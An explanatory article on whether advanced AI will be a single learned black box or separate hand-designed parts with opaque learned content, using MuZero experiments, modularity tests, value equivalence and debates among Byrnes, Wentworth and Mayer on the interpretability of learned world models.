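# Whether advanced AI will be a single black box or separate parts with opaque learned content

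## The parts of a learning system and the two ways they could be arranged

Engineers build most current AI systems by training them. They write a program containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that changes those numbers in response to data until the program does its job well. A finished system can have billions of parameters, none of them labeled. Hardly anyone can say what a given parameter is for, even though anyone with a copy of the system can print them all out.

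Researchers who work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a future system that could do all the intellectual work humans do) disagree about how much of such a system would be unreadable to people. It could be a single black box, in which an automated search has produced the learning method, the knowledge and the reward together, with no boundaries between them that its makers know of. Or it could consist of separate parts with opaque content, where people know what each part is for and how it learns but cannot directly read what it has learned. Steven Byrnes's 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gives the fullest statement of the question. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks separate parts are much more likely.

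### A program that learns to play Pac-Man

Byrnes begins with Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. A program that learns the game uses two algorithms. The inference algorithm uses stored parameters to turn the pixels on the screen into moves. The learning algorithm edits the parameters so that the moves tend to improve. The learned content is whatever the parameters hold after training, such as knowledge of the maze, skill at dodging ghosts, and a sense of which positions are good.

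MuZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, is a real case. It plays Ms. Pac-Man, a sequel with much the same rules, along with 56 other Atari games and chess, shogi and Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it no description of how any of these games work. What they did write was a frame with three neural networks in it:

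- The representation function turns recent screen images into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands in for the current position.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns the next hidden state and the points the move should earn.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of the points still to come.

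Most of the subject's terms refer to parts of this frame. A world model is the part, or the learned content, that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. In MuZero, the dynamics function makes these predictions, starting from the hidden state that the representation function supplies. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, and MuZero's move probabilities are an example. A value function is a learned estimate of the total reward expected from a situation or plan, which in MuZero is the estimate of points to come.

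A planner is a procedure that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results. MuZero's planner is hand-written code that uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In Atari games, it runs 50 simulations for each decision. Each simulation follows a branch of possible moves, using the dynamics function to compute where they lead and the prediction function to evaluate the result. These evaluations steer later simulations toward the branches that look better. The program then picks its actual move at random, with probabilities based on how often the search tried each option.

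The reward function is the code or process that scores what happens and so drives learning. In Ms. Pac-Man, it is the game's scoring. Byrnes (2026) notes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, MuZero would keep producing random outputs forever.

Training goes in a loop. The program plays, and stores the record. The learning algorithm takes a stretch of stored play, runs the networks forward five imagined steps along the moves that the program really made, and compares the predictions with what happened. The quantity it tries to make small is

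$$L(\theta)=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(E^{\text{reward}}_k+E^{\text{value}}_k+E^{\text{moves}}_k\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the three networks, and $k$ counts the imagined steps, starting from 0 at the current position. Each $E$ is an error. The reward error measures the gap between the predicted and actual points. The value error measures the gap between the value estimate and a target, which adds up the points from the next few steps, discounting later ones, and then adds the search's estimate of everything after that. The moves error compares the network's move probabilities with those from the tree search. The term outside the brackets discourages very large parameters. This training is end-to-end, meaning that it adjusts all three networks together based on one final score.

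Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and that the program is free to represent the position in whatever way helps it predict rewards, values and moves. The formula doesn't require the hidden state to look like a maze. So people chose the inputs and outputs of each network and left everything in between to training.

After training, the system can run without the store of past games, the formula, the update procedure or the reward function. It needs only a fixed set of numbers and the code that runs the networks and the search. During play, the search uses the rewards that the dynamics function predicts, so disconnecting the real reward signal would not change any moves.

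The labels on this frame don't fully describe which part does the work, because a learned part can in effect learn to do much of the hand-written planner's job. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the trained program to one simulation, so that it chose moves from the policy alone, it still played the Atari games well, and searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain. They suggest that the policy had by then absorbed the benefits of searching. Search mattered more during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained with a standard search-free objective learned much more slowly and levelled off at a far lower score. Even six simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available moves, were enough to learn an effective policy, and larger numbers did much better.

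Interpretability is the study of what a trained system's internal states represent and how they produce its behaviour. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) applied it to this example in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained their own MuZero models with a decoder, an extra network that converts hidden states back into game screens. In Ms. Pac-Man, for positions like those in recent training, the outlines in the decoded screens generally matched the real ones, but the ghosts were blurry. When the dynamics function had predicted the hidden state, the Ms. Pac-Man character could also be blurry. The errors grew as the program predicted further ahead, especially beyond the five steps covered in training. The program still played well, and Guei and colleagues attribute this to planning, which they say corrects for the errors.

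A blurry ghost in the decoded image could mean that the hidden state lacks the ghost's exact position, or that it holds the position in a form the decoder failed to recover. The models were also easier to read than DeepMind's original because they were trained to make their hidden states decodable and, in the Atari games, consistent with the states computed from real screens. Even a sharp picture of the maze would not explain why the value estimate was high or low.

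### Six statements about machine learning

Byrnes summarizes the general pattern in six statements, which he thinks are true of machine learning today and expects to remain true until transformative AI arrives. They apply to MuZero and to the pretraining of a large language model, the stage in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text.

| Statement | MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man | Language-model pretraining |
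|---|---|---|
| There is an information repository | The parameters of the three networks | The weights (parameters) of a transformer, the usual network design for language models |
| A learning algorithm updates it | Backpropagation, on errors in predicted reward, value and moves | Backpropagation, on errors in predicted text |
| An inference algorithm queries it | Tree search that calls the networks | A forward pass: one run of the input through the network |
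| Both algorithms are readable code that people wrote, with no unlabelled parameters | The search and the update rule | The forward pass and the update rule |
| Readable code also defines every configuration the repository could take | The number, size and type of layers | The transformer architecture |
| The only inscrutable parameters are the repository's content, once learning has run for a while | Whatever stands for mazes, ghosts and good positions | Whatever stands for grammar, facts and skills |

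Backpropagation calculates, for each parameter, which way a small change would move the error. A forward pass is a long series of multiplications and other simple operations in a known order. Both procedures are well understood. Other choices would fit the same six statements. For instance, the repository could be a network of explicit probabilities, and the inference algorithm could be some form of random sampling.

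Only the last statement allows for anything inscrutable, and it doesn't limit what the inscrutable content could be. A repository could hold a table of facts or an algorithm, perhaps even one that learns. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is already a learning algorithm of a sort, because its earlier layers learn things from the input text and its later layers apply them, but he doubts that this sort would suffice for AGI. So all six statements can be true of a system whether the learning that makes it intelligent happens in the readable code or in the unlabelled numbers.

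### Tangled together, or built and then filled

Byrnes describes the two arrangements as two histories of a brain-like AGI, based on his picture of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises that picture as two interacting systems, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as pain and hunger, which act as the reward function. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the whole cortex, to the learning subsystem. This hypothesis is contested, and he expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it. The two histories require only that one part learns and another supplies the reward function.

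In the scenario that Byrnes considers unlikely, an automated search finds both the cortex-like learning algorithm and the reward calculator, "tangled together into a big black box", and the programmer has no idea how the result is structured or what it is doing. The model for this is evolution, which produced the brain's learning machinery and its drives without anybody designing either. The search has to do the main design work, so one that only tunes a few settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, inside an algorithm that people wrote does not count. As an example, Byrnes describes a trained system that contains its own reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and tree search without its makers knowing that either is there.

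He thinks people will probably work out the learning algorithm by ordinary engineering, forming ideas about how it should function, writing code, testing it and revising. They would mostly ignore the rest of the brain and insert a reward function they choose themselves, starting with whatever is easy and obvious, then using trial and error. In his 2026 restatement, he describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where programmers can put whatever they want.

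Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes the second history in more detail, with a diagram of four boxes. The three that learn are a world model, a value function, and a planner, which uses the world model to predict what a plan would lead to and the value function to judge whether that would be good. The fourth box calculates reward, and could be as simple as a check on whether someone is pressing a button. Byrnes presents the design as a natural extension of systems like MuZero. One large difference is that MuZero's learned content stays fixed once training ends, whereas he expects online learning, which would keep changing all three learned parts while the system was in use.

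He also compares this arrangement to biology, again using the Pac-Man example. The human genome corresponds to the repository of code for training and running the Pac-Man program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained program. Evolution has no counterpart in the comparison because engineers fill its role by writing the code.

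Neither arrangement produces a system that people can read in full. The separate-parts design contains a huge unlabelled world model and a value function defined over that model's unlabelled concepts, but people wrote the learning rule, the reward calculation and the connections around them. The single black box also has some readable code around it, because somebody wrote the search that produced it and the test used to pick winners. However, its own learning rule, reward calculation and connections are at unmarked places inside the opaque region. Real systems could also fall in between. One commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* thought it practically inevitable that networks trained on enough variety would learn how to learn. That would put a second, unplanned learning algorithm inside a part whose purpose people thought they knew.

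For interpretability, the arrangement affects where an investigation can start. MuZero's design specified which numbers made up the predicted state of the game, so Guei and colleagues knew where to attach their decoder. An investigator of a single black box would first have to establish whether it contained a world model. For safety, the arrangement affects what developers can deliberately set. They can intervene in a known reward slot, but they still have to decide what to write there, a problem Byrnes regards as unsolved. In the evolution essay he writes that he has "no idea" which arrangement would make safe AGI easier to develop, and that both involve very difficult problems in getting a system's learned goals to match the intended ones. He wants more planning to go to whichever is more likely to happen.

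## What counts as a separate part

MuZero's design has clear divisions, but its three networks train together on a single score, and the trained policy had apparently learned to do much of what the search does. Whether MuZero consists of separate parts depends on what "separate" means. People who call a system modular can mean at least five things, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

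### Five tests

Each meaning corresponds to a check that someone could run on a real system.

- For the code test, give the source code to a programmer who has never seen the system run. A part is separate in the code if the programmer can list exactly which parameters and instructions belong to it.
- For the training test, switch off every error except the one that measures the part's own job, and run one step of learning. If the part's parameters change just as they normally would, the part has its own training signal.
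- For the damage test, disable the part and see which abilities disappear. A part is separate in function if one ability goes and the others stay.
- For the interface test, hold fixed the message that the part sends to the rest of the system, and change everything else inside the part. If the rest behaves as before, the message is the only link, and its size tells how narrow the link is.
- For the swap test, replace the part with one that another team built to the same specification, retrain nothing, and measure how well the system works.

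Passing the code test takes little effort, since anyone can divide a network's layers between two files and name each file. The damage test is easy to misread because damaging one part can stop a function that another part performs, as when cutting a radio's power cable stops the music.

### Insulated rooms and encapsulated minds

Some of these ideas appear in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

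Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. To check for this property, one can tabulate how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles. The high rates should all be between cubicles in the same room, and every rate between cubicles in different rooms should be below some small number, epsilon. Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and whether the parts count as separate depends on how small an epsilon the observer requires.

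Simon thought that very few conceivable systems meet this standard but that many natural ones do, because complex things form faster out of stable subassemblies. He also allowed that the world might look more orderly than it is, because complex systems without this structure could "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". The same bias could affect anyone searching a trained network for modules.

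The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" a stricter meaning in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of his modules. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it is working. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion persists even after the viewer measures the lines, which suggests that the visual system cannot use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

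Fodor believed that perception and language work this way and that general thinking does not. Anything a person knows could turn out to bear on any belief. Even a fact about botany could bear on a belief about astronomy, so a system that forms beliefs can't be closed off from the rest of what the person knows. Fodor concluded that science would struggle to explain such systems. Byrnes's design puts nearly all knowledge into one world model. If Fodor was right about general thinking, people could know exactly what that model is for and still find few useful divisions inside it.

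Later theorists relaxed the requirement that modules be encapsulated. The philosopher Peter Carruthers lets a module use some outside information, as long as it can't draw on all of it. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), define modules by functional specialisation and don't require encapsulation. On their definition, a part could pass the damage test and fail the interface test. A part with a fixed location can also have more than one function. Broca's area, a brain region once thought to be dedicated to producing speech, also plays a role in recognising actions and imagining movements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

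### Five AI systems

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, plays chess, shogi and Go with a similar tree search, but its programmers gave it the rules. When the search tries a move, ordinary code computes the resulting position.

Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. A language model can also call tools, such as a calculator program, by writing out a sum and receiving the result as text.

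A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) argues for building AI from specialised modules and observes that mixture-of-experts models are often still trained end to end. She proposes routing by the kind of input and the task, whereas she describes standard expert routing as serving computational efficiency, so a sub-network called an expert may not specialise in a particular kind of input or task.

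The table applies the tests to one part of each system. The verdicts on MuZero are based on experiments described below, and the others on how engineers usually build these systems.

| System and part | Code | Training | Damage | Interface | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: the game rules | Passes | Passes: training never changes them | Passes: search stops, but the network can still suggest moves | Narrow and readable: positions and legal moves | Passes with any correct rules program |
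| MuZero: the dynamics function | Passes | Fails: one loss changes all three networks | Partly passes: predictions are best for moves the policy favours | Wide: a large unlabelled hidden state | Probably fails: another network would encode positions differently |
| Tuned language model: the reward model | Passes | Passes if developers freeze it before tuning | Passes during tuning; removing it afterwards changes nothing | Very narrow: one score per answer | New scores have no effect without more tuning |
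| Language model with tools: a calculator | Passes | Passes: training never changes it | Mostly passes: the model can do some sums itself | Narrow and readable: text both ways | Passes if the format stays the same |
| Mixture-of-experts network: one expert | Passes | Fails: the shared prediction error trains every expert | Unknown until someone measures it | Wide: unlabelled numbers both ways | Probably fails |

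All five parts pass the code test, so that test can't distinguish a calculator from an expert. The reward model has the narrowest interface in the table, yet replacing it doesn't change the finished language model, because the old scores have already shaped that model's parameters.

### Why MuZero's world model need not model the world

Schrittwieser and colleagues write MuZero's representation function $h$, dynamics function $g$ and prediction function $f$ as

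$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the observations so far, $a^k$ is the move at imagined step $k$, and $s^k$ is the hidden state after it. The outputs $r^k$, $p^k$ and $v^k$ are the predicted reward, the move probabilities and the value estimate. As before, $\theta$ is the networks' parameters.

If the value estimate three imagined steps ahead is too high, backpropagation computes how to change $f$, then $g$, which ran three times to produce $s^3$, and then $h$. An error in the value estimate therefore changes the dynamics function $g$. The loss has no term for the hidden state itself, so training never compares $s^3$ with the state that $h$ would compute from the real screen three moves later. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later variant, EfficientZero, that adds such a term.

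The theory behind this approach is value equivalence. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states, if they give the same Bellman updates. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$, the Bellman update of a state is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r+\gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

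The update is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state $s'$, scaled by a discount $\gamma$. In a game where a door leads with equal chance to a room worth 0 points or a room worth 20, a model in which the door always leads to a nonexistent room worth 10 gives the same update. The model is therefore value equivalent, even though it contains neither real room. It stops being value equivalent if we add a function that assigns 1 to the 20-point room and 0 to everything else, because the true update for this function is one half (ignoring the discount) and the model's is zero. Grimm shows that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect description of the environment is left.

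MuZero's training covers much less than that, only one family of value estimates and the policies the program has followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model of this sort as a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it gets values right even where it gets observations wrong. The theory permits such errors, and several groups have checked how far MuZero's model departs from its environment.

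de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, used MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's true state is just its position and velocity, and their MuZero had a hidden state of four numbers. When they plotted hidden states for the whole range of positions and velocities, the true layout was largely there, although stretched and bent so that states with similar values sat together. So MuZero had learned a good deal about its world without any training to do so.

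They then traced one successful run in two ways. In the first, they encoded every real observation with the representation function. In the second, they encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics function predict the rest. The two paths should have matched, but across experiments they repeatedly ran through different regions of the hidden space. Two networks in the same trained program can therefore use a code for positions differently, even when they are supposed to share it.

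*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the predictions directly, training 30 agents for each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave. The error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even for the agent's own policy and within the number of steps used in training. It was also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents found later.

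He and colleagues then stopped the policy from guiding the search and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that success would depend on the model itself. Search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. With the guidance restored, searching in the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching in the real environment did. The policy seems to keep the search among moves where the model is accurate. The dynamics function therefore only partly passes the damage test, because some of its apparent skill at prediction comes from the policy's choice of which moves to try.

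These were small tasks, and He and colleagues warn against extending the results to programs with additional training losses. The results also vary by game. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 10 seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and found that its search still matched that of AlphaZero, which had the game's actual rules. Guei and colleagues found that more search helped in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man scores fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

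Their Gomoku search trees show that a model can be wrong about a game and still useful for playing it. The dynamics function had serious faults as a simulator. Some branches included moves onto occupied points or continued after the game had ended. These faults did little damage to the value estimates that the search needed, which stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value estimate still favoured Black.

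Joint training can also make a model less accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that predict a range of possible next states and are trained by comparing one sampled prediction with one real outcome. In the simplest case, the loss equals the squared error in expected value plus the variance of the value across the model's predictions. A correct model of the door gets values of 0 and 20, so its variance is 100. A model that predicts the nonexistent 10-point room has a variance of zero, so it gets a lower loss even though it is false. The original MuZero avoids this problem because it always predicts a single next state. For the other models, the paper proposes subtracting the variance from the model's loss and training the value function on a separate loss, which moves the design closer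 to passing the training test.

### Splitting one large world model

MuZero's dynamics function is one network for one game at a time. A general AI's world model would cover far more, so treating it as one part would leave nearly everything inside that part. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which one large world model could be rewritten as a network of smaller ones without losing predictive power.

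They represent a world model as a transducer, a device that receives an input at each step, produces an output and updates an internal memory. For a world model, the inputs are typically actions and the outputs are observations and rewards. With input $x$, output $y$, current memory $r$ and next memory $r'$, fixed probabilities describe the device completely:

$$T(y,r'\mid x,r)=\Pr(Y_t=y,\;R_{t+1}=r'\mid X_t=x,\;R_t=r)$$

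Joining two transducers is straightforward. If a second device $U$, with memory $s$ and output $z$, receives both $x$ and $y$, the probabilities for the pair are the product $T(y,r'\mid x,r)\,U(z,s'\mid x,y,s)$. Two devices with ten memory states each make a combined device with a hundred states. Boyd and colleagues want to start with the hundred-state device and find the two ten-state devices within it.

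Their test uses conditional mutual information, written $I[A;B\mid C]$, which measures how much $B$ reveals about $A$ to someone who already knows $C$. They define a quantity called intransducibility:

$$f(X\Rightarrow Y\mid R)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\left[R_{>t},\,Y_{\geq t}\;;\;Y_{<t},\,R_{<t},\,X_{<t}\;\middle|\;X_{\geq t},\,R_t\right]$$

Each term measures whether the past helps predict the future outputs and memory once the present memory and the coming inputs are known. Boyd and colleagues prove that the sum is zero exactly when a transducer with memory $R$ could produce $Y$ from $X$. This strict condition is related to the interface test and requires the present memory to be the only link between past and future.

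The procedure looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that passes the test, provided the remaining memory can account for the remaining variables. It removes that group as a module and repeats until it can't split the rest any further. In the worked example of a solar-powered Mars rover, the camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the procedure separates navigation first. Battery and temperature form one module because cold affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs power. The rover's commands don't affect the weather, so weather becomes another module.

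If nobody can observe the memory, a second quantity, acausality, can be used to test whether past outputs contain information about future inputs that past inputs don't. If they do, the past inputs alone can't have produced those outputs. Boyd and colleagues also prove that joining the smallest perfect predictors of two processes gives the smallest perfect predictor of the combined process, so a correct split doesn't require redundant memory.

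These results hold only if influence runs in one direction through the network, with no loops, and the probabilities stay the same over time. A rover that turns on its heater when its battery gauge reads high breaks the first condition, because an output affects a later input. The procedure also needs the joint probabilities of all the variables over long histories, which may be impossible to compute, and it can give different answers depending on how it breaks ties. Boyd and colleagues ran no experiments on trained networks.

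They also do not prove that a given world model will split. If everything in it bears on everything else, as Fodor thought was true of general belief, the procedure returns the whole model as one part. Simon's definition allows weak links between parts, but this proof requires exact independence, and Boyd and colleagues expect that practical use would need approximations. The version of the procedure without memory variables depends only on observable behaviour, so it gives the same result for any two machines that behave identically, however different they are inside. Learning about the machine itself requires recordings of its internal activity, and someone has to choose which internal variables to record.

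### Reading a part and verifying it

When someone is trying to understand a system, the code test mainly helps them find where to look. The damage and interface tests matter more because they help show what a part does and what it passes on. It also helps if what the part passes on is in a form people understand. A log of calculator calls is readable without special tools, although it may not explain why the language model made them. MuZero's hidden state carries everything the later networks receive from the earlier ones, but in a format people can't read directly. The training signal affects how hard that format is to interpret, and some training methods are designed to create more readable divisions.

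Verification means showing that a part meets a stated requirement under all the conditions it will face. The swap test matters most for verification, because a part that people can replace freely must have a specification that makes sense without the rest of the system. Engineers can check AlphaZero's rules program against the rulebook once, and the result holds however the network changes. MuZero's dynamics function has no such specification. It is good if it gives correct values for the moves the search will try, and those moves change as the policy learns. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a model that passes a check with the current policy could fail after the policy improves.

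The training test also matters for verification, because a part that shares a training signal with other parts can change whenever one of them makes a mistake. Freezing the part prevents this. A narrow interface limits how much a faulty part can pass on, but even a single reward score can be wrong. With the online learning that Byrnes expects, a check on what any part had learned could be out of date within a day, but a check on the hand-written code and the fixed connections between parts would stay valid until somebody edited them.

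## Why learned content stays opaque when the code around it is legible

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017, chose its moves with a tree search and a neural network that judged positions. The essay *Limits to Legibility* uses it as an example of a system where people can inspect some of the reasoning, "but not the most important part". Anyone can write out the search as a sequence of board positions and follow it, but the network's judgment is more like a feeling about how promising a position is, based on an enormous number of past games.

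Machine learning usually produces opaque content even when the code around it is legible. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". But perhaps the opacity comes from neural networks, and a learning method built on logic or probability would fill the same parts with something readable. In that case, a system of separate parts could eventually do without opaque content.

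### What the labels on a diagram do

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that changing the technology would not make learned content easier to interpret. He starts with a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of those can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to read.

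The first premise is that the mathematics ignores the labels. If $x_1$ to $x_5$ stand for the five nodes in the order above, the diagram amounts to a rule for multiplying probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1)\,P(x_4\mid x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5\mid x_4)$$

Nothing in the rule refers to water. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe his sleep. In that version, the season affects the room temperature and his exercise, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects the next day's productivity. A program using the diagram would compute the same thing if you replaced every label with a random string.

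Wentworth's second premise is that the whole task of interpretability is to connect things inside the system to things in the world. A typical success would be finding a neuron (one unit of a neural network) that reliably activates in response to trees and nothing else.

The third premise is that labelling part of a model does not make that part correspond to what the label names. Suppose a probabilistic model has a node labelled "tree". To find out whether the node tracks trees, an investigator has to ignore the label and study when the node becomes active and what it affects, which is also how one would study a neuron. So a learned model made of logic or probabilities poses the same problem as a neural network. Wentworth thinks it is somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because people aren't misled by labels into thinking they understand the units.

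The second premise is the weakest, because people also want to know how the pieces of a system work together. In an example from the discussion under the post, researchers analysing a neural network discover that it is running a known method of probabilistic inference on a huge Pearl-style diagram. They would have made great progress, even if most of the diagram were still unreadable. Anyone who builds the system from such a diagram knows this from the start. That is a real advantage of separate parts, but the nodes of the diagram remain as mysterious as Wentworth claims.

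### Five parameters or a trillion

Byrnes agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks the title goes too far. Suppose a probabilistic program needs M unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs N, with M much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be more interpretable in some sense, but practically nobody can interpret either.

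The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so the difference must come from the absolute numbers. A person who understood one parameter per second would get through 5 in five seconds and 5,000 in under an hour and a half, but a trillion would take more than 31,000 years. Byrnes expects any system capable of AGI to have millions or more unlabelled elements, whatever they are made of.

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful about program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that explains some data. People decide in advance which programs the computer may consider, and they can build those programs from meaningful pieces. A program that generates handwritten letters can be made of pen strokes, and one that models a series of measurements can be made of trends, cycles and sudden changes. The search may give variables useless names, but a reader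 who knows the pieces can still work out what the program does, and language models might then supply better names. The commenter doubted that the approach would work well for low-level visual patterns and thought it more promising for things with clearly defined parts, such as furniture.

Byrnes accepts the handwriting example but doubts that the approach will scale to a model of the whole world. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated and would have to include social conventions and hunches about which mathematical technique to try. He asks how anyone would automatically attach English labels to the intuitions of the physicist Edward Witten doing mathematics, or of Martin Luther King Jr. writing a speech.

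The commenter answered with examples of large models that people do understand, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of them, but they are useful and far easier to interpret than a neural network, so size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, teams of people wrote all three and chose the names and divisions as they went, so none is an example of a large *learned* model with readable structure. The commenter acknowledged that program synthesis is only beginning to reproduce people's ability to write such models.

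### Who writes "tires are black"

Johannes Mayer, another AI safety researcher, wants people to design the algorithms of intelligence directly. Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence* (2024) describes an ideal world-modelling program that has no unlabelled parameters but builds a world model that has many. In this pure case of the separate-parts arrangement, the program would stay fixed and only the world model would change.

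Byrnes answered that it is hopelessly impractical for programmers to write every fact like "tires are black" into the source code. A learning algorithm must therefore find such facts in unlabelled data, and the result will be a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The AI's goals would then refer to these unlabelled entities, so it would be hard to guess how those goals would apply in new circumstances.

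Mayer took the second option and said that even such a list would be a lot of progress, since the internal structures of neural networks are less clear than that. He also argued that nobody needs to read the world model directly if they can change the code that generates it to guarantee certain properties. He compared this to programming rules that make software easier to follow, such as a ban on the "goto" command, which lets a program jump to an arbitrary line. Such a rule applies to every program, regardless of what the program is about.

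He also thought Wentworth's argument was misleading, and gave modular arithmetic as a counterexample. This is arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small neural network that had learned to do these sums. It represented numbers as angles, using the mathematics of Fourier transforms, and combined them with identities such as

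$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $n$ is where the count wraps around, and $k$ is a whole number. Adding $n$ to either number turns the angle through $k$ full circles, so the sum wraps around automatically. A programmer would write `(a + b) % n`. Mayer argues that the Fourier method would be harder to understand than this even if someone translated it into Python with good variable names. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect how readable a system is, regardless of how its parts are labeled.

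Mayer is right about that example, but Byrnes replied that it isn't typical, because the short Python version has no unlabelled parameters and no AGI could do real-world tasks that way. He said a more realistic comparison is between an image classifier with 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python with 1 million nonsense variable names. The Python is easier to understand, but not by much. When Mayer guessed that a readable classifier might need only hundreds of lines, Byrnes objected that people can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of objects, and a program has to store those differences somewhere.

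Mayer and Byrnes also disagreed about what the constraints could achieve. Mayer suggested limiting how deeply the system searches for plans, or finding the smallest set of concepts a task requires, which might leave the system unable to think about manipulating people. Byrnes replied that nobody knows what search depth is safe, and that a dangerous plan could be simpler than the intended one. And an algorithm that can learn from a street scene that cars exist will also learn that people exist. Even if programmers built a special module to represent people, concepts of people could still appear in the learned content of other modules.

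Programmers can enforce a rule about the form of learned content without knowing what each entry means. They could require, for instance, that no concept link to more than ten others, and check this automatically. But to enforce a rule against representing manipulation, somebody would first have to identify which entries represent it. Byrnes thinks that most of what matters for safety depends on meaning in this way, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating one. Mayer had shown that knowing the generating algorithm gives people some control over the learned content, but he hadn't found a way to use that control for the purposes he cared about. He admitted that he did not know which property would keep dangerous content out of a world model.

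Byrnes considers better readability only a minor reason to prefer Mayer's approach, and thinks other considerations may outweigh it. An AGI built this way could need far less computing power, so many more people could run one. It might also lack whatever safety language models gain from relying on human concepts.

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence or implements the predictor. Cole Wyeth cites this result in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could exist but would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He compares this to transformers, which have a fairly simple training procedure but become extremely complicated language models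 once trained.

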